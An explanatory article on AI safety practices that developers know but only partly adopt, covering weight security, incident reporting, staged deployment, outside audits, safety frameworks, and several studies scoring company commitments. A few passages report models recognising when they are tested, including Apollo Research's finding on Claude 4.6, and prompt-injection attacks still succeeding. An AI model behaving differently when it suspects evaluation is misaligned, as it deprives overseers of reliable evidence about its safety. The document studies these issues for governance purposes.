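# Known but unadopted AI safety practices

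## AI developers, their safeguards and the gap between knowing and doing

Known but unadopted AI safety practices are safeguards for advanced AI that people already understand but that developers use only in part or not at all. The implementation gap is the difference between the safeguards people understand and those developers use. Most writing about AI risk concerns a different problem, alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Nobody has solved alignment for highly capable systems. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers still struggle to specify the behaviour they want precisely enough for models to show it reliably in real use. Solving alignment would not close the implementation gap, because developers would still need to protect an aligned model from theft.

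### From training to release

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of general capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but there is no single agreed test for who counts. California's Senate Bill 53, included in AGORA's public database of AI laws and policies as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The companies that signed a set of commitments in Seoul in 2024 instead defined frontier models by ability, as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. The two tests can give different results, since a developer can train a model on the answers of another that took far more computing power and get much of its ability.

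Modern AI models learn from examples rather than from hand-written rules. During training, software repeatedly adjusts the strengths of the connections in a large network to improve its outputs. These strengths, called weights, are numbers stored in a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it. Some developers publish the file for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, and that its safeguards are easier to remove.

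The same report divides development into stages. A company first collects and cleans its data. Pre-training then takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and gives the model its broad knowledge. In post-training, the company refines the model for particular uses, often by rewarding wanted outputs and penalising unwanted ones, and tests it between rounds. It then adds other software, such as filters that block harmful requests, and deploys the system, which it continues to monitor and update after release. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

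Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model in its own work, often before any public release. AI models now write most of the code at major AI companies, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal use as upstream of release, because a company that speeds up its research with its best unreleased model is also shaping what it will release later, and when. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the subject, acknowledges a significant gap in what outsiders know about how companies deploy models internally. Legal terms can also obscure this use. In SB 53, "deploy" covers only making a model available to third parties, although separate provisions deal with internal use.

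### Four practices

Frontier AI developers have counterparts to four safety practices of drug makers: locking up dangerous stock, reporting side effects, testing a new medicine on a few people before selling it to everyone, and letting inspectors into the factory.

Protecting model weights means limiting which people and machines can access them, and watching for intruders and disloyal staff. A thief who copies the weights gets the model without the developer's monitoring, and can remove the refusals added in training.

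Incident reporting means telling an authority, other developers or the public about harms, failures and near misses. Others can then check their own systems for the same fault before it hurts someone.

In staged deployment, a developer expands access to a model in steps and reviews the evidence before each step to decide whether to proceed. Faults can then surface while few people have the model and the developer can still withdraw it.

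Third-party access gives outside evaluators the models, information or staff time they need to check a developer's claims. Some may work inside the company for a while, ideally with access like an employee's.

An AI developer can do all of this without having solved alignment, just as a drug maker can do it without knowing exactly how the medicine acts in the body.

### From promises to law

Governments first got companies to promise these practices. On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* lists eight. Companies promised to let outside experts attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to work toward sharing information about risks with each other and with governments, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. Under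 the fairly concrete wording on model weights, companies should limit access to staff whose jobs require it and run a programme to detect insider threats.

The companies' commitments left out staged deployment. Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies had not said how red-teaming results would affect whether they released a model, or how they would decide whether to publish its weights. A company could therefore find a serious problem and still release the model without breaking any of these commitments.

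At a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced a longer text and a longer list of signatories. Sixteen companies signed, including Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Under the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and to publish a safety framework before the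 next summit, in France. If a company could not keep the risk below its thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model. This partly closed the gap that Ee and O'Brien had found, because a bad result now had a consequence, at least on paper. Companies still did not have to involve outsiders, only to explain "how, if at all" they did so.

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first in September of that year. In METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of the twelve policies available by March 2025, nine elements recur:

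| Element | What the developer writes down | Policies with it, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Abilities that would pose severe risk and call for new safeguards | 9 |
| Weight security | How it will keep unauthorised people from the weights | 11 |
| Deployment mitigations | How it will prevent misuse of dangerous abilities | 11 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When it will stop a release | 8 |
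| Conditions for halting development | When it will stop building the model | 7 |
| Full capability elicitation | How it will avoid underestimating a model in tests | 7 |
| Timing of evaluations | When and how often it will test | 9 |
| Accountability | Who inside and outside the company will check compliance | 10 |
| Updates | How it will revise the policy | 12 |

Most companies described how they would protect their model weights, but noticeably fewer specified when they would halt development or deployment. METR found neither halting condition in the policies of Cohere and xAI (xAI's was still a draft), though both companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul.

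The core of a framework is a rule that certain safeguards must be in place if a model gains a certain ability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes such a rule for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic filters dangerous content, vets the users it exempts from filtering, pays for reports of ways to bypass the filters and adds security for the model weights.

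It has proved hard to tell whether the "if" condition has been met. When Anthropic (2026) announced an earlier version of the policy, it reported that its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge. It can therefore no longer argue that the risk is low, but the tests are too weak to show that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive. The company applied the safeguards as a precaution, but a less patient developer could decide from the same evidence that they weren't needed.

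Lawmakers then took up the framework idea. Under SB 53, which California enacted on 29 September 2025, a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must write, publish and follow a framework. It must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including the security of unreleased weights, the use of third parties to assess risk, the response to serious incidents (which the law also obliges developers to report) and the risks of internal use. The law does not specify how strong the security must be or how much an outside assessor must see. It does forbid materially false statements about following the framework, so a company that writes down a strong safeguard takes on a legal burden it could avoid by keeping the document vague.

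In the European Union, the 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice accompanies the AI Act and covers similar topics. In their *Second Key Update*, Bengio and colleagues list it among several new official frameworks that emphasise transparency, model evaluations and incident reporting, and say it is too early to know whether these will achieve their aims. New York's RAISE Act also calls for published frameworks, according to Anthropic's announcement.

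### Why a risk persists

Some risks persist because nobody knows how to fix them. Alignment is a clear example, because developers have no solution to adopt. They cannot rely on testing alone either. The International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio et al.) finds that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be.

Other risks persist although the fix is known. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, largely place sexual images of children in this group. Developers can filter abuse material out of training data, and tools exist to detect and label generated images. They write that the science is comparatively mature and that progress is mainly limited by the need for common standards, adoption and safeguards that people cannot easily remove.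 Making safeguards hard to remove is partly a research problem, especially for open-weight models, so even this risk is not purely a matter of adopting known fixes.

A known fix may also work only if rivals act together. If one company pauses development to add safeguards while the others continue, it loses customers and influence, and the world may be no safer because the developers with the weakest protections then set the pace of development. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem. Since February 2026, it has separated the measures it will take regardless of what other companies do from those it recommends for the whole industry. It says the situation has not yet arisen.

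Weak protection against the theft of model weights has all three causes. Restricting access to the staff who need it requires no new science, and companies promised to do it in 2023, yet one study that Bengio and colleagues cite found that companies kept their voluntary promises least in weight security. RAND, an American research organisation, grades protection for weights from SL1, against amateurs, to SL5, against top-priority operations by the most capable states. It calls SL5 "currently not possible", in words that Anthropic quotes, and expects that developers will need help from the national security community to reach it. A state that fails to steal one developer's weights can also try a rival with a similar model, so how much the world benefits when a company guards its weights depends partly on how well its competitors guard theirs.

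Sorting safeguards this way involves judgement, and a company has an obvious reason to describe an expensive measure as one that only the whole industry can take. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, notes that Anthropic now recommends to the whole industry some measures that its previous policy presented as the company's own commitments. In its favour, Anthropic also volunteered that it had put its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse in place alone and at reasonable cost. That admission makes it harder for any developer with similar resources to argue that those measures must wait for the rest of the industry.

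Why do developers fail to use, or only partly use, safeguards they understand? Bengio and colleagues hold that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, but alignment remains unsolved. How much of the risk, then, does the implementation gap explain?

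## What makes a safety practice known and what counts as adopting it

The size of the gap between known and adopted safety practices depends on how "known" and "adopted" are defined. If every sensible-sounding proposal counts as known, developers appear to be ignoring hundreds of fixes. If a practice counts only once someone has proved that it prevents AI disasters, almost nothing qualifies and the gap nearly disappears. "Adopted" is also ambiguous, since a company may use it for a practice it has only promised to follow or for one it follows every day.

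### Four tests for a known practice

It is reasonable to call a safety practice known if it meets four conditions:

- Someone has set out the steps in enough detail for a competent team to follow them.
- The practice has worked somewhere, either in AI or in another industry.
- Informed experts largely agree that developers should use it.
- Developers can start without waiting for new science.

Incident reporting meets the conditions for a known practice fairly easily. A developer can begin with a form, a deadline and someone to read the reports. The 2026 Singapore Consensus points out that competing aircraft manufacturers already pool their accident data. Alignment does not meet the first condition, because nobody can yet write down the steps for achieving it.

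A track record in another industry is weaker evidence than one in AI. A reporting scheme that works for aircraft, where crashes are obvious, could miss many AI harms, because nobody may notice when a chatbot slowly talks a lonely user into a delusion. The best evidence is that a rival developer already uses the practice. This is the reasoning behind the peer ceiling, the score a developer would get by matching the best rival on every criterion.

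A practice can qualify even if completing it requires new research, because the condition about new science applies only to starting it.

The list deliberately leaves out proof that a practice reduces AI risk. The Singapore Consensus describes a dilemma in which early safeguards against an emerging risk may turn out to be unnecessary or useless, but waiting for clear evidence can leave some risks neglected. Requiring proof would mean waiting, possibly for a very long time when the disaster has never happened. Proof fits better as the last stage of adoption, once a developer has used a practice for long enough to measure its effects.

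### What the expert surveys found

Expert agreement is the easiest of the four conditions to measure. In spring 2023, before any company had published a frontier safety framework, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues invited 92 experts to judge 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), which reports the survey, uses that term for companies trying to build AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Fifty-one experts responded, using a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

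On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with a given practice and 4.6% disagreed. The mean score was 1.39. Several statements concerned weight security, incident reporting, staged deployment or third-party access:

| Practice | Statement | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights | Labs should guard against espionage by states and companies | 1.6 |
| Protecting model weights | Labs' security should eventually match or exceed that of intelligence agencies | 1.4 |
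| Protecting model weights | Labs should track all copies of the weights | 1.3 |
| Incident reporting | Labs should report accidents and near misses to governments and other labs | 1.7 |
| Staged deployment | Labs should start with few users and expand as confidence in the model's safety grows | 1.3 |
| Third-party access | Labs should commission outside audits before deploying powerful models | 1.8 |
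| Third-party access | Labs should give independent researchers access to deployed models | 1.2 |

Even the least popular statement, that labs should notify other labs before deploying a powerful model, scored 0.4.

These high scores may partly reflect who answered. Schuett and colleagues chose people with a record in AGI safety and governance, and they acknowledge a likely bias toward experts they already knew. About half of the respondents worked at the labs. The statements came partly from what labs already did or planned to do, so some respondents were in effect endorsing their own employers' practices.

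The wording also made agreement easy. It is easier to agree that labs should deploy models in stages than to agree that a lab should hold back a finished product for three months while a competitor sells one. Schuett and colleagues suspect that their abstract wording raised the scores. They did not specify when labs should adopt each practice or ask respondents for their reasons.

Two reviewers for The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public evaluations of research, rated the paper highly but raised similar concerns. *Unjournal evaluation of Towards best practices in AGI safety* reports one reviewer's observation that the survey captured agreement in principle rather than the trade-offs of real governance. It also includes the objection that the results do not support the paper's conclusion that labs need better risk management. This objection seems right, because the survey collected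 opinions about what labs should do and no data on what they were doing.

Respondents from the labs gave higher scores on average (1.54) than those from civil society (1.36) or academia (1.16). This makes it harder to blame weak adoption on doubts about the practices among the labs' own safety experts, although those experts may not set budgets or release dates.

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) came closer to asking whether safeguards work. They invited 303 experts and received answers from 76, whose fields included AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The experts rated 27 measures for technical feasibility and effect on large-scale risks. The three that did best were sharing incident reports and security information, third-party audits before deployment, and risk assessments before deployment.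 In each of the survey's four risk areas, more than 60% of experts agreed that these measures would be effective.

The broader range of fields partly addresses the complaint about the 2023 sample. But three-quarters of the people invited did not reply, and the two surveys are not entirely independent, since Noemi Dreksler of GovAI worked on both. Uuk and colleagues also told respondents to assume that the law required each measure and that developers carried it out well, under proper oversight. An expert could rate outside audits highly under those assumptions and still think that the audits companies now arrange achieve little.

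Newer surveys have reached more people but provide less evidence about particular practices. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, mainly about their attitudes. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, using the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's reasoning and can revise their answers.

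Saeri and colleagues asked about 24 risks over the next five years under two scenarios. In the first, companies and governments carry on as they are. In the second, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The average estimated chance of catastrophe from AI with dangerous capabilities was 21.5% in the first scenario and 12% in the second. For AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, it was 21% in the first and 12% in the second.

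On these figures, affordable safeguards would remove a large share of the danger, though less than half. The comparison is rough because Saeri and colleagues described the second scenario only briefly, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different sets of policies. Their results support the view that adoption matters, but they cannot show which safeguard would reduce the danger.

### Safeguards that only partly qualify

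Defence against the most capable states meets only some of the four conditions. RAND has described what SL5, the highest level on its scale, would require, but nobody has built it for AI, so the complete defence is not a known practice. Some of its parts are known practices, such as limiting staff access and tracking copies of the weights. The lack of a complete defence doesn't excuse a developer for skipping those parts.

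Numerical limits on acceptable risk are routine in nuclear power. Engineers estimate how often pumps, valves and operators fail, and combine these figures into a yearly chance of damage to the reactor core, which regulators can compare with a limit. An AI developer could easily set a limit, but it would have no accepted way of telling whether its model exceeded it. Bengio and colleagues' Second Key Update reports a lack of clear methods for defining acceptable levels of risk, linking a model's capabilities to those levels and choosing safeguards to match. It adds that a company's limit is often implicit in decisions such as delaying a release, rather than based on measured evidence of harm.

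Expert estimates do not yet fill this gap. Saeri and colleagues note that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, and their experts put 18 of the 24 risks at or above 10% if nothing changes. Taken literally, these estimates would justify drastic action, but they are averages of people's beliefs, and Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes in their definitions could push a risk across the 10% line. So a developer can already state how much risk it would accept, which the experts of 2023 favoured with a score of 1.4, but showing that it has stayed within that limit still requires new science.

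Outside audits looked like a settled practice in 2023, when 98% of respondents to a survey by Schuett and colleagues supported them. The Singapore Consensus cites a later finding that complicates this. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, found that Claude 4.6 frequently remarked on being tested, and concluded that its own evaluations could not provide reliable evidence that the model was aligned.

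A model's ability to recognise tests weakens some audit evidence much more than the rest. If a model carries out a cyberattack in a test, the auditor learns that it can do so, whether or not it recognised the test. If the model behaves well, the auditor learns much less, because it may have recognised the test. An auditor can also check things that do not depend on the model's behaviour, such as who can copy the weights or whether the company ran the tests described in its policy. Those checks remain known practices, but judging from a model's behaviour whether it is aligned does not currently qualify as one.

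### Some risks have better-understood safeguards

Whether a safeguard is known also depends on the risk it addresses. More than 100 people from 13 countries, including staff of AI developers and government safety institutes, met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on research priorities. The resulting Singapore Consensus describes some areas as far more mature than others:

| Area | What developers can already do | What researchers still have to work out |
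|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of children | Filter abuse material out of training data; detect and label generated images | How to make safeguards survive when someone retrains an open-weight model |
| Biological weapons | Filter dangerous biology out of training data | Which capabilities filtering can suppress, and how to filter accurately at scale |
| Prompts that bypass safeguards | Train models against known attacks, which makes new attacks more laborious | How to stop skilled attackers reliably |
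| AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision | Give agents identities, so that people can trace their actions | How to detect and repair the harm they do, especially in groups |
| Loss of human control over AI | Measure some of the abilities involved, such as self-replication | How to estimate the likelihood of losing control |

Preventing AI-generated sexual images of children is the clearest case of a mature science with poor adoption. Developers could easily share filters for training data, and none gains anything from having abuse material in its data. Yet the number of photorealistic AI videos that appear to show child sexual abuse rose by more than 26,000% between 2024 and 2025, according to an Internet Watch Foundation estimate cited in the Singapore Consensus. In a UNICEF study across 11 countries, 1.2 million children disclosed that someone had turned their images into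 sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year.

Better adoption would not have prevented all of this. Some commercial services lacked effective safeguards that they could have copied from other companies. But capable open-weight video models also contributed, and users can remove many of their protections. The implementation gap explains the services' failure much better than it explains the misuse of open models.

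In one experiment, removing text about biological hazards from the training data made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning the material as methods applied after pre-training did. A developer could reasonably start filtering such text on that evidence, but could not assume that filtering would work equally well for cyberattacks, because researchers do not yet understand which capabilities it can suppress.

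These maturity ratings are expert opinion, and the experts had met to set a research agenda, which gave them some reason to find open problems. Their judgment on child safety is more persuasive for that reason, since they saw adoption rather than science as the main constraint.

### Five stages of adoption

Knowing what to do and getting developers to do it are separate problems. At a workshop that Schuett and colleagues held during their survey, one participant distinguished obstacles to working out best practice, such as the lack of agreed audit criteria, from obstacles to spreading it. Obstacles to spreading it included fears that rivals would not follow and that a company's own records of risks would become evidence in a lawsuit.

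Adoption itself comes in degrees, which form a rough ladder:

1. A developer promises to use the practice.
2. It writes the practice into its policy, in enough detail for others to recognise a breach.
3. Its staff carry the practice out.
4. Outsiders check that they do.
5. Someone shows that the practice reduces risk.

A practice that succeeds at one stage may fail at the next. For example, Cohere and xAI made promises at Seoul about halting dangerous work, but Cohere's policy and xAI's draft did not include them. The study of voluntary promises that Bengio and colleagues cite suggests that companies usually write weight security into their policies but go no further. Outsiders may underrate companies on security, because a developer with excellent security has good reasons not to publish the details.

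Watermarking shows the opposite pattern. A watermark is a subtle signal in an AI-generated image, recording or text that identifies its origin. The same study found that companies kept their promises best on tools of this kind. But Bengio and colleagues report that people can remove or forge watermarks with fairly simple editing. A developer can watermark everything its model produces, let outsiders confirm it, and still do little to stop a determined forger.

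Few developers give outsiders enough information to check their work. Bengio and colleagues describe an OECD analysis of 20 organisations that had reported on their AI risk management. Few published their full methods or systematically tested whether their documented controls matched what happened in practice. Other studies found that even leading companies with safety frameworks often had no system for connecting incidents to those frameworks, which makes it hard for them to learn which safeguards failed.

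Showing that a practice reduces risk is the hardest stage. Developers can measure some effects directly. For example, they report that prompt-injection attacks, which use specially written inputs to get around a model's safeguards, succeed less often than before. Attackers who get ten tries still succeed about half the time. But these figures measure a weakness in the model, not the resulting harm to people. Developers also can't show that a practice lowers the accident rate for a kind of disaster that has never happened, because there is no rate to compare against.

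It is fair to ask whether a developer's staff follow its weight security policy and whether an outsider has confirmed that they do. The developer controls both, and neither depends on solving a scientific problem. It would be unfair to fault the developer for lacking proof that its weight security has prevented a catastrophe.

The steps toward adoption do not always happen in order, because a company may do something it has never promised to do. In 2023 Schuett and colleagues found no public statement that Anthropic monitored how people used its deployed models, but they strongly suspected that it did. A company's promises, or lack of them, are therefore weak evidence of what it does.

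The gap between known and adopted practices can look much larger or smaller depending on which stage of adoption is counted. A count of written policies shows rapid progress, since the number of companies with frontier safety frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12. But in November 2025, Bengio and colleagues concluded that the overall effectiveness of the industry's safeguards remained uncertain, partly because developers and researchers had few shared ways of measuring it.

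## Measuring how far developers fall short

Outsiders can rarely observe work inside AI companies, so most attempts to measure the implementation gap start from what companies publish. Researchers have scored the promises in companies' safety frameworks, looked for evidence that companies kept their promises to the White House, and asked an expert panel to grade companies' overall conduct. Scores for individual companies range from 8% to 83%, largely because each group set a different standard.

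### Scoring the promises in safety frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the twelve safety frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit. Their paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, uses 65 criteria adapted from practices in older high-risk industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They did the work at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in managing AI risk.

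A company scored 0% on a criterion if its framework did not mention the subject, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Commitments worded as "we may consider" scored lower than those worded as "we will". Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others reviewed all 780 scores. The study gives the reasons for each score, so readers can see where they disagree.

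Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The standard is deliberately aspirational, since nuclear power and aviation have had decades to develop their methods. A score of 34% therefore does not mean Anthropic has dealt with a third of the risk. Comparing companies, as the peer ceiling does, is more informative.

To calculate the peer ceiling, Stelling and colleagues took the highest score any company had achieved on each criterion, multiplied it by the criterion's weight and added up the results:

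peer ceiling = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w₆₅m₆₅

Here w is a criterion's weight, m is the best score on it, and the weights add up to 1. With three invented companies and three equally weighted criteria, the calculation looks like this:

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 75 | 0 | 25 | 33 |
| Company B | 0 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Company C | 25 | 25 | 0 | 17 |
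| Best score | 75 | 50 | 25 | 50 |

The median company scores 25 and the best one scores 33, but a company that copied the best practice on every criterion would score 50.

The ceiling for the twelve real frameworks is 54%, three times the median and 20 points above Anthropic's score. The study's abstract gives 51%, which follows from a ceiling of 28% for risk analysis. That 28% must be too low, because OpenAI alone scored 28% on risk analysis and other companies beat it on some of the criteria. The detailed results give a risk analysis ceiling of 39%, which produces the overall ceiling of 54%.

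### Unadopted practices or missing methods

The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, and the distance between the median and the ceiling varies a lot between them:

| Group | What the criteria cover | Median | Peer ceiling | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | Who decides, who challenges the decision and who audits it | 20% | 75% | 55 |
| Risk treatment | Security, safeguards against misuse, and monitoring | 21% | 54% | 33 |
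| Risk identification | Finding dangers and working out how they could cause harm | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk is acceptable, and which measurements call for action | 17% | 39% | 22 |

Stelling and colleagues suggest that AI companies may fall short on governance because they haven't adopted established practices. Banks, airlines and nuclear plants have long used risk committees and internal auditors, and a few AI companies have adopted them too. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% for its management risk committee, while nine of the other eleven companies scored zero. OpenAI and Naver each scored 90% for board oversight. Shortcomings in risk analysis may instead reflect a lack of mature methods. No company defined the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity, and none scored above 10% for setting a numerical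 target for its safeguards, such as the maximum share of attempts to bypass them that may succeed.

The interpretation of the governance scores is convincing, because a company can set up a risk committee without any new science. The interpretation of the risk analysis scores is only partly convincing. Almost every company scored zero for asking outsiders how much risk would be acceptable, which depends more on willingness than on method. Google DeepMind also made its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research less precise. One version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example, and the next referred only to substantial acceleration from "historical rates".

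A low peer ceiling shows that no company has made a strong promise, but companies may still know how to make one. All twelve companies scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference, although a lawyer could draft that promise in an afternoon. None scored above 10% on looking for unidentified kinds of risk, although an early version of OpenAI's framework had set up a workstream for this. In such cases, the ceiling understates what companies could do now.

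In other respects, the gap between the median and the ceiling overstates how far developers fall short. Adding a company can raise the ceiling but never lower it. Suppose a fourth company joins the invented example and scores 0, 0 and 75. Its average of 25 leaves the median unchanged, but the ceiling rises from 50 to 67. The gap could widen in the same way as more AI companies publish frameworks, even if the companies already scored change nothing. Taking the best of twelve scores also favours any score that the researchers happened to set too high.

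It is also unclear whether one company could carry out all the best practices at once, or whether a practice that works for one company would work for another. Anthropic's 34% is a more cautious benchmark because it reflects what a single company has written down. The median company could gain 16 points by copying Anthropic, compared with 36 by copying several companies.

Some of the best promises come from companies without the most advanced models. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score belonged to a company outside the leading five, which Stelling and colleagues list as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. The leaders may have something to learn from the others, or companies with less capable models may find strict promises easier to make because they face less pressure to act on them. G42's scores are also harder to interpret because SaferAI helped write its framework and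 then graded it, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. The ceiling doesn't depend mainly on companies outside the leading five, though, because on each of the other 49 criteria, one of the five earned or tied for the top score.

The median is biased upward because the study covers only companies that published a framework. Six others, including Mistral and Zhipu, had promised one at Seoul but not published it. Counting those six as zeros would lower the median from 18% to between 13% and 14% without changing the ceiling.

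All these figures describe documents, and a company's practice may differ from what it wrote. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results. A company can also score well while keeping its commitments badly, for example by setting a danger threshold too high to catch a dangerous model in time, or by hiring auditors who lack the expertise to find anything. Fines of up to $1 million per violation under SB 53 may bring practice closer to the written commitments, although it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

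### Looking for evidence of kept promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which Bengio and colleagues cite, comes a step closer to measuring what developers do in practice. It examined all 16 companies that had signed the 2023 commitments: the original seven, eight that joined in September 2023, and Apple, which joined in July 2024.

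The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, taken word for word from the original text. A company earned a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 contained enough evidence, so leaks and press reports did not count. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

Companies earned 52% of the points on average, according to the published abstract. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points, and Apple lowest, with four, though Apple signed a year after the first group. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

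Weight security had the lowest average of the eight commitments, at 17%. Its three questions covered cybersecurity for model weights, insider-threat programmes and limits on staff access. Eleven companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two of the three points each. (The paper's results section gives the average as 22.9%, but with eleven zeros and no full marks it could not have been higher than 21%.)

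Secrecy could explain some of this. Wang and colleagues concede that full openness about security could weaken it, and the companies had never promised to publish details of their defences. But answering the questions did not require much detail. Anthropic earned its point for insider threats by indicating that it had a programme, which is of little use to a thief. Some disclosure is possible, since for each of the three questions at least one company disclosed enough to satisfy it.

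Secrecy probably lowers the score for weight security, but it does not seem to be the main reason for low scores, because companies also leave out things they have every reason to announce. They had promised to reward outsiders who find flaws in their systems, and a reward that nobody hears about attracts no reports. Yet companies averaged 34% on this commitment, and eight scored zero. Salesforce, for example, pointed to its existing reward programme but did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

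Some of the zeros also mean less than they seem to. The White House asked the same things of every company, including some that mostly do not develop models and so have few weights to protect. The commitment covered proprietary and unreleased weights, so it was an awkward fit for Meta, which was then publishing the weights of its Llama models. The 17% average is good evidence that companies disclosed little about weight security in 2024, but much weaker evidence about how well they protected their weights.

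The highest average, 92% for watermarking and related tools, is inflated because companies that made no audio or image models passed these questions automatically. Among the eight companies that did make them, the average was 84%, still higher than for any other commitment.

### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses a wider range of evidence, including company documents, safety tests, news reports, lawsuits over alleged harm and a survey answered by five of the nine companies it covers. The Summer 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six areas and uses information available by 3 June 2026.

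Seven experts graded the companies from A to F, each covering the areas that matched their expertise. They could give more weight to the indicators they thought most important, so an expert could count one serious failure more heavily than several good policies. The institute averaged their grades within each area and then averaged the six areas. It keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how far the experts disagreed.

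Anthropic received the top grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Alibaba Cloud a D-. The other three companies, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, failed.

The letter grades can exaggerate small changes. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), to a C when its score dropped from 2.31 to 2.28 on a scale where an A is worth 4. Anthropic, at 2.66, was 0.04 short of a B-.

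Companies did worst in "existential safety", which covers their preparation for extreme risks from AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. In the full report's grade tables, Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and every other company an F. The Future of Life Institute states in its two-page summary that no company exceeds a C-, which is true but wrongly suggests that at least one company earned that grade. The best grade in the previous edition was a D.

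A D+ in this area only partly measures the implementation gap. The experts graded companies on things they could do tomorrow, such as supporting outside safety researchers or monitoring how their own staff use their models, but also on whether they had a credible strategy for controlling very capable AI, which nobody can simply adopt because alignment is unsolved. The governance grades are a closer measure of adoption, and ranged from a B for Anthropic to an F for four companies.

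The institute is also an advocate. It says it wants the index to create reputational pressure on companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes its chair, Max Tegmark, as saying in the press release that companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". A company can lose credit on the index for not endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe, or for not answering the institute's own survey.

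This probably did not lower the overall grades much. Both indicators are among the ten in the information-sharing area, where most companies got their best or joint-best grade. The institute chose the indicators and the outside experts, but the experts assigned the grades. Their criticism of four leading companies for weakening pledges to pause development is based on public documents.

### Why the same company gets such different scores

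Nine companies appear in at least two of the three measurements:

| Company | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues | White House promises, Wang and colleagues | Overall grade, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 80% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | 83% | C |
| Meta | 21% | 67% | D+ |
| Google (DeepMind) | 20% | 77% | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | 73% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 18% | 67% | Not graded |
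| xAI | 16% | Did not sign | F |
| Nvidia | 16% | 50% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 8% | 43% | Not graded |

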